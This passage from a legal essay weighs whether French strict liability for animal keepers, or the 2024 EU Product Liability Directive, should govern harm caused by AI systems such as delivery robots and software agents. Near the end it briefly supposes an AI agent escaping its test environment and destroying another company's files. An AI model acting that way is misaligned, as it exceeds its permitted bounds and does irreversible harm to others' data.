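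This is a good objection to the Swiss rule, under which a keeper escapes liability by proving that he supervised the animal with due care. A court can decide how closely a farmer should watch a bull much more easily than how closely a firm should watch a robot it bought to work without supervision. The French rule avoids this problem because liability does not depend on how well the keeper supervised. It applies to pigeons, which fly where they like, to horses ridden in public, and expressly to animals that have escaped.

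Another argument from Métille and Guyot does affect French law. They would hold people liable for creating a danger by releasing a robot only if the robot is immature, since a finished one often makes fewer mistakes than a person. Strict liability could therefore fall on the safer option. If a courier on foot knocks somebody down, the victim must usually prove fault, but the keeper of a delivery robot would pay however safe the robot was. French law already accepts this result for animals. A safer robot would also cost its keeper less, because it would cause fewer accidents.

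One proposal is to register robots like cars before they enter open spaces and to require insurance. The robot itself would be liable, up to the insured sum. Strict liability for the keeper, combined with compulsory insurance, would protect victims at least as well without making the robot a legal person.

Defining normal behaviour is a bigger difficulty. Where a victim must prove that an animal behaved abnormally, judges know roughly what dogs and horses do. They have no such standard for a general-purpose AI system, because the same model may write letters, advise patients and delete files. Deleting files is normal for an agent asked to clear a disk but not for one asked to draft a letter, so the standard would have to depend on the task and the setting. The setting can already matter for animals, since the two dogs in the 2019 case behaved abnormally only because there were horses below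 them.

Such a standard would deal with gross failures, but it would be less useful for occasional errors that are expected overall and can't be predicted individually. If a system recommends a dangerous dose once in ten thousand answers, a lawyer could call the error abnormal because it is rare, or normal because the error rate is well known.

The Ministère de la Justice's *La réforme du droit français de la responsabilité civile* (2019), the report of a working group at the Paris Court of Appeal, proposes a standard that could be used for AI. It would rewrite the draft reform's rule on things so that a thing is defective if it lacks the safety people can legitimately expect, or if its position, state or behaviour is abnormal. Legitimate expectations are easier to apply to AI than the habits of a species. But product liability already uses that test, so an AI rule modelled on animal liability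 would no longer draw much on the law on animals if it adopted this standard.

### Harm done by something intangible

Animals bite, kick and frighten people, while software can also defame somebody, reject job applicants because of their sex or lose a customer's money. The French animal rule is not limited to physical injury, so this difference does not in itself rule it out. The dispute is about whether anybody can have custody of something with no physical form.

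A large majority of the working group agreed with the draft reform that the general rule should cover only tangible things. One of the group's worries was that a rule covering intangible things might apply to information, so a publisher might have to pay for an error in a cookery book without being at fault. The group also warned that the law must have suitable ways to compensate people for harm caused by algorithms or data.

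Some specialists the group mentions would accept that risk. They would extend the rule to software and even to intelligent services, and hold the keeper of the structure (here, the program) liable. The group was not sure that the distinction between structure and behaviour could still be applied to AI that learns beyond its original program. It urged the ministry to develop suitable rules for AI but proposed none itself. Its task was to examine the reform from the point of view of business, and its members included representatives of the employers' federation and the Paris chamber of commerce, so its majority does not represent French legal opinion as a whole.

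By contrast, the Paris Cour d'appel's later note for practitioners, *Comment réparer les préjudices économiques résultant de l'usage d'un système d'IA ?*, dated 1 June 2025, suggests that Article 1242 could apply to an AI system in the custody of a professional, such as the business that deploys it. The victim would have to prove that the system played a part in the harm and that the defendant had custody of it. The note also suggests using the distinction between structure and behaviour to divide liability between the provider and the business.

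The note is about economic loss and uses the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which covers software without a body. It therefore seems to assume that somebody can have custody of software. However, it does not discuss the argument that the rule covers only tangible things, and it acknowledges that there is no settled case law. Until a court decides the point, somebody who loses money because of a purely digital agent cannot count on strict liability in France.

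### Sentience and scale

Since 2015, Article 515-14 of the Civil Code has recognised animals as sentient living beings. Nobody has shown that AI systems are sentient, but this does not affect who is liable for harm. Article 515-14 concerns the status of animals, and it leaves them subject to the rules on property except where other laws protect them. The liability rule is two centuries older and did not change when Parliament recognised animal sentience. French courts also impose much the same liability on keepers of inanimate objects, such as boilers.

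The difference in scale matters more, because a dangerous dog can attack only the people near it, while a faulty update can affect every copy of an AI system at once. If an update made thousands of delivery robots swerve without reason, the animal rule would require the victims to sue many courier firms, and each firm would then try to recover its money from the same developer. It would be simpler for the victims to sue the developer. Insurance would also be harder to arrange. Insurers can cover dog owners cheaply because few of their customers' dogs bite on the same day, whereas a bad update would produce all the claims together.

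### The developer as manufacturer

The developer of an AI system designs it, sells it and often keeps changing it, whereas a dog has no designer. European law therefore relies mainly on product liability, which has no equivalent in the animal rule.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a directive of 1985. It makes manufacturers liable without fault, but only if their product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The new directive expressly treats software as a product. Its preamble (*Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) adds that this includes software in the cloud and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer.

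Like the French working group, the EU's legislators did not want strict liability for information, so the preamble excludes the content of media files and e-books. Courts may therefore have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is a defect in software or incorrect information.

The directive also deals with Métille and Guyot's concern that, under product liability, it would be very hard to prove a defect in a robot whose behaviour depended largely on what it had learned. A manufacturer could also escape liability under Swiss law by proving that the defect did not exist when it put the robot on the market.

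Under the new directive, a court assessing a defect must consider the product's ability to keep learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This is the closest the directive comes to the animal rule, because the product's independence does not excuse its manufacturer.

A manufacturer can still argue that the defect arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update within its control. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The developer in the delivery robot example could not avoid liability by arguing that the robot was safe until the previous night's update.

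An AI developer, like any manufacturer, is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was within its control. A developer might use this defence when a model does something that no available test could have revealed. A victim could reply that the defect was the system's capacity for unexpected behaviour, which everybody knew about. Member states may exclude the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify this in the public interest.

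The animal rule has no such defence. The working group even proposed stating in the Code that the keeper of a thing is liable for defects that nobody could detect. A courier firm that knew nothing about programming could then be liable for a hidden defect in a program while the company that wrote it was not.

The directive protects victims well when several companies are involved. If a robot's maker installs another company's defective model, the victim can claim the whole sum from either company. A business that substantially modifies a system outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, counts as a manufacturer. An outsider's interference does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm, and a security weakness can be a defect. The French animal rule protects victims less, since such interference can free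 the keeper from liability.

Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable for defects in the software.

### Proof and harm under the directive

Victims must prove the harm, the defect and the causal link between them. Someone without access to the system's code or records could find this nearly impossible, so the directive makes each step easier. A victim who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court may require this evidence in a form that is easy to understand. It must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

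The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm;
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. It also mentions products that lack the logging functions required by law, and this could help when an AI system leaves no record of what it did.

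If there is a defect and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. A person suing over an AI system can show this difficulty without explaining how the system works. Defendants may rebut all these presumptions.

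The preamble also lets a court find a product defective without examining it if another from the same production series has already been proved defective. Copies of software are usually more alike than goods from a factory, so a victim of a bad update could benefit from someone else's successful claim, at least if both copies were running the same version.

The directive covers a much narrower range of harm than the French animal rule. It applies to death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover pure economic loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. ActuIA gives the example of the bank JPMorgan Chase, which warned in October 2026 that customers who gave their login details to an AI agent would bear any resulting losses. The directive would not help those customers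 recover the money from the agent's seller.

Companies cannot claim for their own losses either. In the earlier example, where one company's agent escapes from its test environment and destroys another company's files, the directive would not compensate the second company, but an animal rule that covered software could.

### France's deadline and the abandoned proposal

Member states must bring their laws into line with the directive by 9 December 2026. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. Legal 500's *France product liability* notes that the old French rules will continue to govern earlier products. An older AI system could still come under the new rules if it changes substantially through an update or continuous learning, because the preamble treats such a change as a new release.

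France has been slow to transpose the directive. In December 2025 Houlié, a member of parliament, asked the justice minister in *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853* when Parliament would see a bill, and whether it would be part of the long-delayed reform of civil liability. On 27 January 2026 the ministry sent the Paris Bar a draft that would amend Articles 1245 to 1245-17 of the Civil Code, which contain the current French rules on defective products.

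Kowalski (2026), the Bar's rapporteur, found in *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive* that the draft did not expressly mention psychological harm, the loss of private data or the liability of companies that make software components. The last omission could cause trouble in AI cases, because the company that sells a robot often did not build the model inside it.

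It is doubtful that France will meet the deadline. On 3 December 2026, actuEL Direction juridique's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain* reported that Parliament had still not passed an earlier bill adapting French law to EU law, and that the government had just introduced another. The new bill, which appears in Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne*, covers consumer law and many other subjects, but it is not clear that it includes product liability. If France is late, victims will have to rely on the existing articles, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Judges must interpret those articles in line with the directive as far as they can.

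The European Commission had also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in September 2022. It was based on fault, so the victim would still have had to prove that the defendant had done something wrong, and a careful user would not have been liable. According to the Paris guidance note, courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence and presumed that the fault had caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, though the defendant could have rebutted that presumption.

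The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026) dates the formal withdrawal to 6 October 2025 and notes that the EU has no general liability regime specific to AI. National law on fault therefore remains important for financial loss and discrimination. The guidance note suggests that French judges could still make proof easier by inferring causation from serious, precise and consistent evidence, as the Civil Code already allows.

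France could also add a rule for AI modelled on its liability for animals. Unless the EU's Product Liability Directive expressly allows it, member states may not make manufacturers' liability for defects stricter or weaker than the directive does, but they may keep liability that rests on other grounds. The preamble's examples include operators' strict liability for harm done by genetically modified organisms. A rule based on custody would probably be compatible with the directive, but one that made developers strictly liable because their software was defective would be harder to defend.

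### What the victim would have to prove

The table assumes that France extended its animal rule to AI, including software without a physical form.

| | Animal rule | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the victim can sue | The keeper | The manufacturer and, in some cases, others in the supply chain |
| Fault | Not required | Not required |
| What was wrong with the system | Nothing, if it was moving and touched the victim; otherwise, abnormal behaviour | A defect, which the court sometimes presumes |
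| Causation | The system's active part, which the court presumes after contact with a moving machine | A link between the defect and the harm, which the court sometimes presumes |
| Harm | Any harm that French law compensates | Injury and damage to private property or data, but not pure economic loss |
| Defect that nobody could have discovered | The keeper still pays | The manufacturer may escape liability |

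The pedestrian knocked down by the delivery robot would find the animal rule easier to use than the directive once she had identified the keeper. She would only have to show that the moving robot hit and injured her. Under the directive, she would also have to show that the robot was defective. She could ask for its records, and the court would presume a defect if the developer failed to produce them. But the records might show that the robot had avoided the bin as safely as anybody could expect. The developer would then owe her nothing, but the courier firm would still have to pay under the animal rule if it was the keeper.

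The directive could be more useful to a cyclist who fell while avoiding the robot. Because the robot did not touch him, the animal rule would require him to prove that it had behaved abnormally, and Article 1243 has no disclosure rules to help him. Under the directive he could obtain the records, and if a defect was still too technically difficult to prove, he would only need to show that one was likely.
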